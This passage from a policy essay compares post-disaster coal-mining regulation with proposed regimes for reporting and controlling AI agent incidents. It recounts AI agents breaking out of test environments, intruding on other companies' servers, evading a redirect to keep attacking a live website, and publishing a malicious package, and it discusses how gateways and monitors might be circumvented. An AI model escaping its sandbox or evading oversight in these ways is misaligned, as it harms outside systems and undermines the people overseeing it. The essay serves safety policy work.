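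Other researchers are more sceptical. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* argues that no reliable evidence shows that the 1977 Mine Act made mines safer. In *Data Mining Mining Data*, the economists Kniesner and Leeth found that MSHA's enforcement had very small effects on injuries. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents and the safety policies* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that safety policies had some effect on coal mine accidents in China, but a correlation cannot rule out other causes.

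The most useful study for judging rules made after disasters is by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*. They used American records from 2000 to 2014, a period with five disasters that each killed at least five people. They left out the mines where the disasters happened and looked at what changed at other underground coal mines in the same state:

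| Second year after a disaster | Change |
|---|---|
| Deaths per hour worked | Down 80% |
| Less severe accidents per hour worked | Down 18% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Down 11% |
| Managers in the state's coal industry | Up 41% |

Inspections of these mines did not increase, so the improvement apparently did not come from tougher enforcement. People at the mines may just have become more careful, which would be consistent with Brady's review of Queensland deaths. Anyone who compares deaths before and after a new rule therefore risks crediting the rule with improvements the disaster would have produced anyway.

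Five disasters are a small sample, so the 80% figure is probably imprecise. The study also compares mines in different states during the same quarter, so it cannot detect the effect of a federal rule that reached every state at once. The study does report no measurable change in severe accidents after the MINER Act.

A single death had a much weaker effect. Inspections increased at the mine where it happened and less severe accidents fell by 14%, but severe accidents did not change significantly. This is a reason not to rely on companies to learn from deaths that attract little attention.

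Improving safety also reduced production. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that the coal production lost after a disaster was worth about 2.5 times as much as the deaths and injuries avoided, valuing each life at $6.5 million. A higher value, such as the $9.2 million that MSHA used for the sensor rule, would lower the ratio. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found a smaller gap for "flagrant" violations, a category the MINER Act created with penalties of up to $220,000. After a mine was cited for one, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost production was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

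None of these studies examines the rules on seals, rock dust, sensors or tyres separately. Evidence from other industries suggests that what a rule requires matters a great deal. Dyreborg and colleagues found that physical safeguards prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when workplaces did not have to decide whether to use them. Legislation helped less, but even a modest effect can prevent many injuries if a law covers a whole industry. The review found too little evidence to judge audits and certification, on which the global tailings standard depends heavily.

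### Chosen cases and the last accident

Most of these cases ended in a rule, which makes accidents look more likely to produce rules than they are. *Policy Shock*, a book on responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, has the same problem. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), acknowledges that the book covers cases in which change typically followed a crisis. It suggests American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises that produced no significant regulatory change. The intervals in the table therefore show roughly how long rules took when they arrived, not how likely an accident was to produce one.

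The abandoned haulage rule provides a partial check. The agency and technology were the same as for continuous mining machines, and sensors could have prevented more deaths. When MSHA proposed each rule, about 7% of haulage machines had sensors, compared with 3% of continuous mining machines. But the technical problems were harder for haulage machines, and a new administration took office 16 months after the proposal. The earlier rule had taken almost three and a half years to finish, all under one president. At that pace, the haulage rule would not have been finished until early 2019, so the slow process gave a less sympathetic administration time to drop it.

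Another objection is that rules made after disasters address the last accident instead of the next one. Birkland (2009) wrote that disasters create pressure to "do something" and questioned whether governments learn the right lessons. Romano found in *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that American financial laws passed after crises often received less open debate than others, and sometimes no hearing, though they had a much greater impact.

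The tyre deaths partly support this objection. Deflating tyres before removing them, the main lesson of the first two deaths, would not have saved MacDonald. Lawmakers can also fail to address even the last accident, as California did when it left out any requirement for a driverless car to check for someone underneath before moving.

But mining accidents repeat themselves more than this objection assumes, and if the causes recur, the last accident is a reasonable guide to the next. Michael Quinlan, an Australian researcher on workplace safety, reviewed 23 fatal mine incidents in five countries and described the recurring causes in an article for Hazards. He blamed conscious decisions by managers and governments, and considered "safety culture" too vague an explanation. *Learning from the past* (Quinlan, 2016) lists explosions at three Queensland coal mines that killed 13 people in 1975,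 12 in 1986 and 11 in 1994.

Quinlan also found little difference between the failures behind single deaths and those behind disasters, according to his publisher, Federation Press, and recommended that researchers study near misses too. This is compatible with the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's warning about safety indicators after Grosvenor, because regulators can learn from how one person died without treating a low injury count as proof that a mine is safe.

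Regulators can avoid fitting a rule too closely to one event by using earlier evidence, as they did with the rock dust rule. Upper Big Branch made that rule urgent, but its content came from six earlier explosions and from tests that NIOSH had started before the disaster. Birkland's later work also holds that learning after a disaster relies on experience from earlier ones, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. Regulators of AI agents have only a few months of publicly reported intrusions to draw on, so they are more likely to write a rule around one company's mistake.

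## What a working system for AI incidents would need

A regulator of AI agents needs to hear about more incidents than it does now, and find out more about each one, to avoid writing rules around one company's mistake. It then needs a way to turn what it learns into safeguards that every developer must have or match. No AI law yet covers all these steps. Queensland's coal mining law covers most of them, and the state's inquests and inquiries have shown where it tends to fail.

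### A reporting trigger that covers near misses

Near misses matter partly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws lessons from nine American industries, including aviation, dams and healthcare. It cites one estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt, so regulators miss most of the evidence.

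Lawmakers can list the events that developers must report or describe them in general terms, and companies can exploit either approach. Wei and Heim describe how car makers took advantage of unclear American rules by denying that faults were related to safety, though one later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Precise rules can also leave gaps. Some states did not require companies to report a data breach if the data was encrypted, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

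A sensible trigger would combine a list of specific events with a general clause. The list could include an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment, using login details nobody gave it, or switching off its monitoring. The general clause would cover any other event that exposes a weakness other developers may share. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* suggests a similar clause for near misses. The duty should also cover unreleased models, because one powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended covering them in September 2026.

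Lawmakers should test any definition on past cases before enacting it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested eight criteria this way and found design flaws that cause current frameworks to systematically miss incidents.

The main drawback of a broad trigger is the number of reports it would produce. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Many would probably fall below a reasonable threshold, because the count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions. But Queensland's inspectors had far fewer reports to read and still missed the pattern in Grosvenor's methane reports. One remedy is to require companies to do some of this analysis themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power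 Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that some financial rules already require firms to group their incidents and look for common causes.

Deadlines involve a similar trade-off. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, while slides from NIST's May workshop warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Queensland largely avoids the problem by requiring a quick notice first and a full report later. Wei and Heim think this approach could also suit severe AI incidents.

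### Evidence, and an investigator who can demand it

Investigators can often go back to the wreckage for months after a mine explosion, but an AI developer can delete a test environment in seconds. The law should therefore specify what developers must keep, including records of what the agents did and wrote, network traffic, and the exact model and settings, so that an investigator can run the test again. GovAI recommends specifying this data and finding more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner.

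A harder choice is whether the investigator should also be able to punish companies. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. American aviation separates the two jobs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and NASA collects confidential reports from aviation staff, but neither regulates airlines. NASA's system has received more than two million reports since 1975. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly favours independent investigators for AI and a separation between reporting and liability.

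An investigator of AI incidents would still need legal power to demand records, enter premises and question staff. As in Queensland, the law could stop prosecutors from using people's answers against them. Someone might then escape punishment for something they admitted. If the law protected the interviews but not the underlying logs, victims and prosecutors would still have much of the evidence. However, Wei and Heim warn that companies expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so failing to preserve evidence needs its own penalty.

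Investigations also cost money. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. The model access METR used to review the Hugging Face attack would have cost 4% of that budget.

### Alerts that omit dangerous detail

The regulator should alert other developers within about a week, even if nobody has established the full cause. The alert should describe the agent's task, the limit it crossed and what developers should check. It does not need to include working attack code or name systems that are still vulnerable.

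Some developers will need more detail to find the same weakness in their own systems. The regulator could send them a fuller version, but would have to decide who receives it. Sending it only to a few trusted companies makes a leak less likely, but leaves out small developers, who may have the same weakness and fewer people to find it. A reasonable default would be to send it to those few companies first and publish it once the affected organisations have fixed the weakness.

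Removing the developer's name would probably achieve less. EU aviation law requires this kind of anonymity for incident reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the AI Act, but warns that detailed categories can reveal the source of a rare incident. Readers could often guess the developer anyway, because few companies train the most advanced models.

Early alerts will sometimes be wrong. Even Anthropic changed its explanation of its own models' intrusions within two months. The regulator should therefore state in each alert how confident it is, and reissue the alert if the explanation changes.

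### A standards group with a deadline

Since developers can ignore an alert, the regulator should decide soon after issuing one whether the hazard needs a standard. An AI standards group could have three months to agree on a draft before the regulator publishes its own. A short deadline makes mistakes more likely, so the group needs to invite public comments. Without public comments, MSHA might have adopted a sensor rule that pushed machine operators into the path of shuttle cars.

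Deciding who should represent the people affected is difficult. Coal miners have unions, but Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has virtually none, and most of the people at risk do not work for AI companies. Seats could go to companies that host software, a public body such as Services Australia and independent security researchers for a standard on test agents, and to bereaved parents, young users and clinicians for a standard on companion chatbots.

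These members would slow the work somewhat and would need pay and technical help. But without them, large developers could write a standard they already meet and smaller rivals cannot afford. Gailmard and colleagues warn that companies may lobby for regulation to protect themselves from competition.

### Follow the standard or match it

Queensland's recognised standards are a good model for AI because there is little evidence yet about which safeguards work best.

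It is hard to decide when a developer's own method is good enough. A coal mine that uses its own method must achieve an acceptable level of risk, but there is no agreed acceptable level for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harms and risks as the first of ten gaps in the United Kingdom's framework for AI safety. An AI standard would therefore need its own test, such as measuring how often an agent gets past the safeguard in a fixed number of attempts.

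Regulators also have to choose when to check an alternative. Approval in advance, which MSHA requires, catches poor methods early but could delay a developer's work for months. Under Queensland's approach, a developer could switch immediately, but a poor method might fail before anyone examined it. As a compromise, regulators could make developers file their evidence before switching and require approval only for the most dangerous tests, such as those run without a model's usual safeguards.

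### When to make a safeguard compulsory

If a standard is not enough, the regulator could require a specific safeguard. It should say in advance what would justify this. For example, it could require all of the following:

- The failure could seriously harm people outside the company, or has happened at more than one developer.
- Independent tests show that the safeguard works, even against agents that try to get around it.
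- Inspections show that several developers neither follow the standard nor match it.

A published test makes it harder for a regulator to overreact to one incident or to put off a decision indefinitely, but it also lets companies argue in court that the evidence falls just short of the test. The regulator would also need an emergency power like MSHA's so that it could act on grave dangers without waiting for inspection results.

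Inspectors should arrive unannounced and run the standard's test themselves instead of relying on a company's records. They should also check how well developers look for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies a lack of robust monitoring procedures as a central problem.

Fines may not deter large developers. Losing its permits probably mattered much more to Cruise than being fined. An AI regulator should therefore be able to stop a dangerous test or suspend a model. The UK government cannot currently do either, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A mistaken order could be very expensive, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

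Each compulsory safeguard should also have a review date, perhaps a year after it takes effect. Regular reviews might have caught the outdated American rock dust limit much sooner. But frequent reviews would make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists regular chances to weaken a rule. To limit these problems, the safeguard should stay in force unless the regulator decides to change it.

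### Where four existing proposals stop

Researchers have already proposed many of these parts. Wei and Heim set out seven choices in designing a reporting system, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. GovAI focuses on gaps that the 2026 intrusions exposed. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) deals only with extreme threats, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

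| | What developers report | Who investigates | What other developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use | Independent investigators, for sufficiently serious events | Nothing specific, though they would learn the lessons |
| Wei and Heim | Severe harm by law, with voluntary channels for much of the rest | Depends on the system's purpose | Depends on the system's purpose |
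| Ortega | Any event that weakens the safety argument for a released system | A government agency with access to the system | Adopt the improvements the agency requires |
| CSET | Certain incidents by law, others voluntarily | A new independent agency | Nothing specific, though the agency would make recommendations |

Ortega's proposal comes closest to producing required controls. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security, with evidence for every claim. One claim might be that the system cannot help a non-expert find and exploit security flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their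 safeguards.

This definition includes near misses without a long list of them. But the proposal covers only systems that are already public, so it would miss incidents involving unreleased models. It also relies heavily on the agency's analysis of what went wrong, and even a specialist regulator can make mistakes, as MSHA did in its first draft of the sensor rule.

CSET's proposed agency would make recommendations, as coroners did after the tyre deaths in Queensland, and companies could presumably ignore them. GovAI goes further by recommending that developers plan how to fix their failures and that someone check that they do. But it recommends only sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry, so competitors might not have to act on them. Wei and Heim include regulatory action among the possible responses to a report, but they limit their study to reporting systems, so they do not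 explain how a regulator should choose a safeguard.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response or corrective action.

### An illustration: approved lists for test agents

An approved list for network access, one of the safeguards in the US guidance of October 2026, shows how the parts could fit together. A gateway checks every connection a test agent tries to make and blocks any that the list does not allow. The incident and dates below are invented.

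| Date | Step | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A developer discovers that a test agent has logged in to another company's server | None yet |
| 2 March 2027 | The developer notifies the regulator and the other company | Reasonable grounds to think the agent left its test environment |
| 8 March 2027 | The regulator alerts all developers to check what their test agents can reach | Logs confirming the connection |
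| 31 March 2027 | The developer submits its investigation report | A documented account of how the agent got out |
| 31 May 2027 | The independent investigator publishes findings | Open network access probably made the intrusion possible, and an approved list blocks it when investigators rerun the test |
| 31 August 2027 | The standards group finishes its draft after public comment | Broad agreement among experts that the method is sound |
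| 1 October 2027 | The "follow or match" standard takes effect | Published answers to the main objections |
| 1 April 2028 | The regulator decides to make the safeguard compulsory | All three parts of the published test, including six months of inspection results |
| 1 July 2028 | The binding duty starts | No further proof |
| 1 July 2029 | First review | New tests on the latest models |

The standards group would have to settle awkward details. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October 2026 by Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI. Agents given an impossible task started attacking the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they found the real site's numerical address and went back to it twice. A gateway therefore has to block every unapproved address, including numerical ones.

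The list also has to distinguish between actions on the same site. A programming test may require downloading software from PyPI, but Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package there. The standard could allow downloads and block uploads.

Intrusions are rare, as Anthropic's search of its own records showed, so ordinary test runs would provide little evidence that the list works. Investigators would learn more by provoking the behaviour, much as NIOSH set off explosions at Lake Lynn. They could give agents impossible tasks and compare how often the agents escape with and without the list. If no agent escaped in 300 independent runs with the list, investigators could be about 95% confident that the true escape rate under those conditions was below 1%. This would be good evidence for a standard, but a developer that runs thousands of such tests would still need to monitor its agents.

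Suppose inspectors then visit ten developers. Five use approved lists, two run their tests on computers with no outside connection, and three only tell their agents to stay offline. The isolated computers meet the standard, but instructions don't because an agent can disregard them. The regulator could prosecute the three developers one by one, but each could argue at length that its instructions were good enough. They could no longer argue this if there were a binding duty to use either an approved list or isolated computers.

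It would also make some useful tests harder. Unless the duty included an exception, for example, developers testing how an agent researches a topic would have to give it saved pages instead of the open web. This is a good reason to try the standard before making it compulsory.

### Keeping up with the models

This invented timetable produces a standard in seven months, which is fast compared with mining. Queensland took 27 months to approve its tyre standard after the coroner's findings in 2014. Even seven months may be slow for AI. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double 7.5 times in 27 months.

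| Time taken | Example | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Brazil's dam ban | 1.1 times |
| 5½ months | Emergency rock dust standard | 2.9 times |
| 7 months | Standard in the illustration | 3.8 times |
| 16 months | Binding duty in the illustration | 22 times |
| 27 months | Tyre findings to standard | 181 times |

If the trend held, agents that could manage one-hour tasks at the start of a 27-month process could manage tasks of about four and a half working weeks by the end. The trend may not last that long, and longer tasks do not make agents more dangerous in direct proportion. But by the time regulators finish a standard, the agents it was written for could easily be out of use.

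A gateway that blocks unknown addresses should stay effective longer than a list of suspicious phrases to look for in an agent's reasoning, because the gateway depends less on how the agent thinks. The list could be out of date within months, and a more capable agent might still find a flaw in the gateway. The standard could therefore set a lasting aim, such as keeping test agents away from outside systems, and put the technical details in an annex that the regulator can update within weeks.

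### How far the mining comparison holds

Mining hazards are much more stable than AI models. Methane explodes at the same concentrations as it did a century ago, so engineers can rely on old tests, but a new AI model may behave differently from the one that caused an incident. This is a strong reason to repeat tests and review rules often, though it applies more to controls that rely on training the model to behave well than to safeguards around the model, such as network limits.

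AI inspectors would also have far fewer sites to visit than mine inspectors, since only a few companies develop the most advanced models. A regulator could probably contact all of them in a day. But a fault in one popular model can affect millions of users, whereas a mine's faults mostly threaten its workers.

Other AI systems are much more widespread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. They also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A duty on a few large developers would not reach everyone who runs such a model, and a developer cannot recall a model that people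 have already copied. Regulators would probably need to set separate duties for cloud companies and businesses that use agents.

It is often clear who has been hurt in a mining accident, even if the cause takes months to establish. AI harms can be harder to see. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, and lawyers can argue for years about how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide. However, unlike mine investigators, who could never rerun the explosion at Sago, AI investigators can rerun an incident many times and change one detail at a time, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 intrusion.

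Mining and AI regulation differ most in jurisdiction. A Queensland inspector can visit a local coal mine, but an Australian AI inspector would have no automatic right to enter OpenAI's offices in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most frontier models are developed by companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Governments could make access to their markets depend on cooperation with investigators, but a developer might choose to leave a small country's market instead.

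Countries could instead agree on a common standard and accept each other's inspections. The tailings standard shows that an international text is possible within 18 months of a disaster, though governments would still have to make it law. Without coordination, developers could face many overlapping duties. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents across 22 American federal agencies.

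### Voluntary sharing, lawsuits or licences instead

Many in the industry would prefer to share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents leading AI developers, argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other minor events. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that compulsory reporting start with only narrowly defined, severe events, because broad duties can overwhelm a regulator with poor reports. NASA's aviation system shows that a voluntary channel can work well.

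Neely adds that private organisations have often developed safety standards before governments did. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which assessed ships, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories from 1894 to test electrical devices. Trajectory and Epoch published accounts of the October attack though no law required them to.

However, voluntary systems depend on companies wanting to take part. When American railways copied NASA's system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour by itself. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general.

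Companies' own plans are not a reliable substitute either. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, published OpenAI's description of its formal incident plans, which included escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Those plans did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Voluntary reporting is still useful for minor events, but even if companies shared all their information, a careless developer would not be required to adopt a safeguard.

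Lawsuits can compensate victims and penalise carelessness without the government first having to choose a safeguard. The chatbot lawsuits also prompted quick changes. But a near miss usually leaves nobody with a loss to sue over, and companies can settle before a court decides what went wrong, as Character.AI did. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for court cases. Liability would probably work better alongside a recognised standard, which judges could use to assess a developer's precautions.

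Licensing could prevent harm by making developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. This is attractive if a single failure could be catastrophic, because a system built on incidents can only respond after something goes wrong. But a licence for public release would not have covered the tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face, so regulators would have to license dangerous tests or the companies running them. They would also need a lot of expertise and money before the first application arrived, and Gailmard and colleagues doubt that American agencies have enough of either. A licence would be more practical for enforcing standards, since a developer that repeatedly ignored them could lose its permission to operate, as Cruise did.
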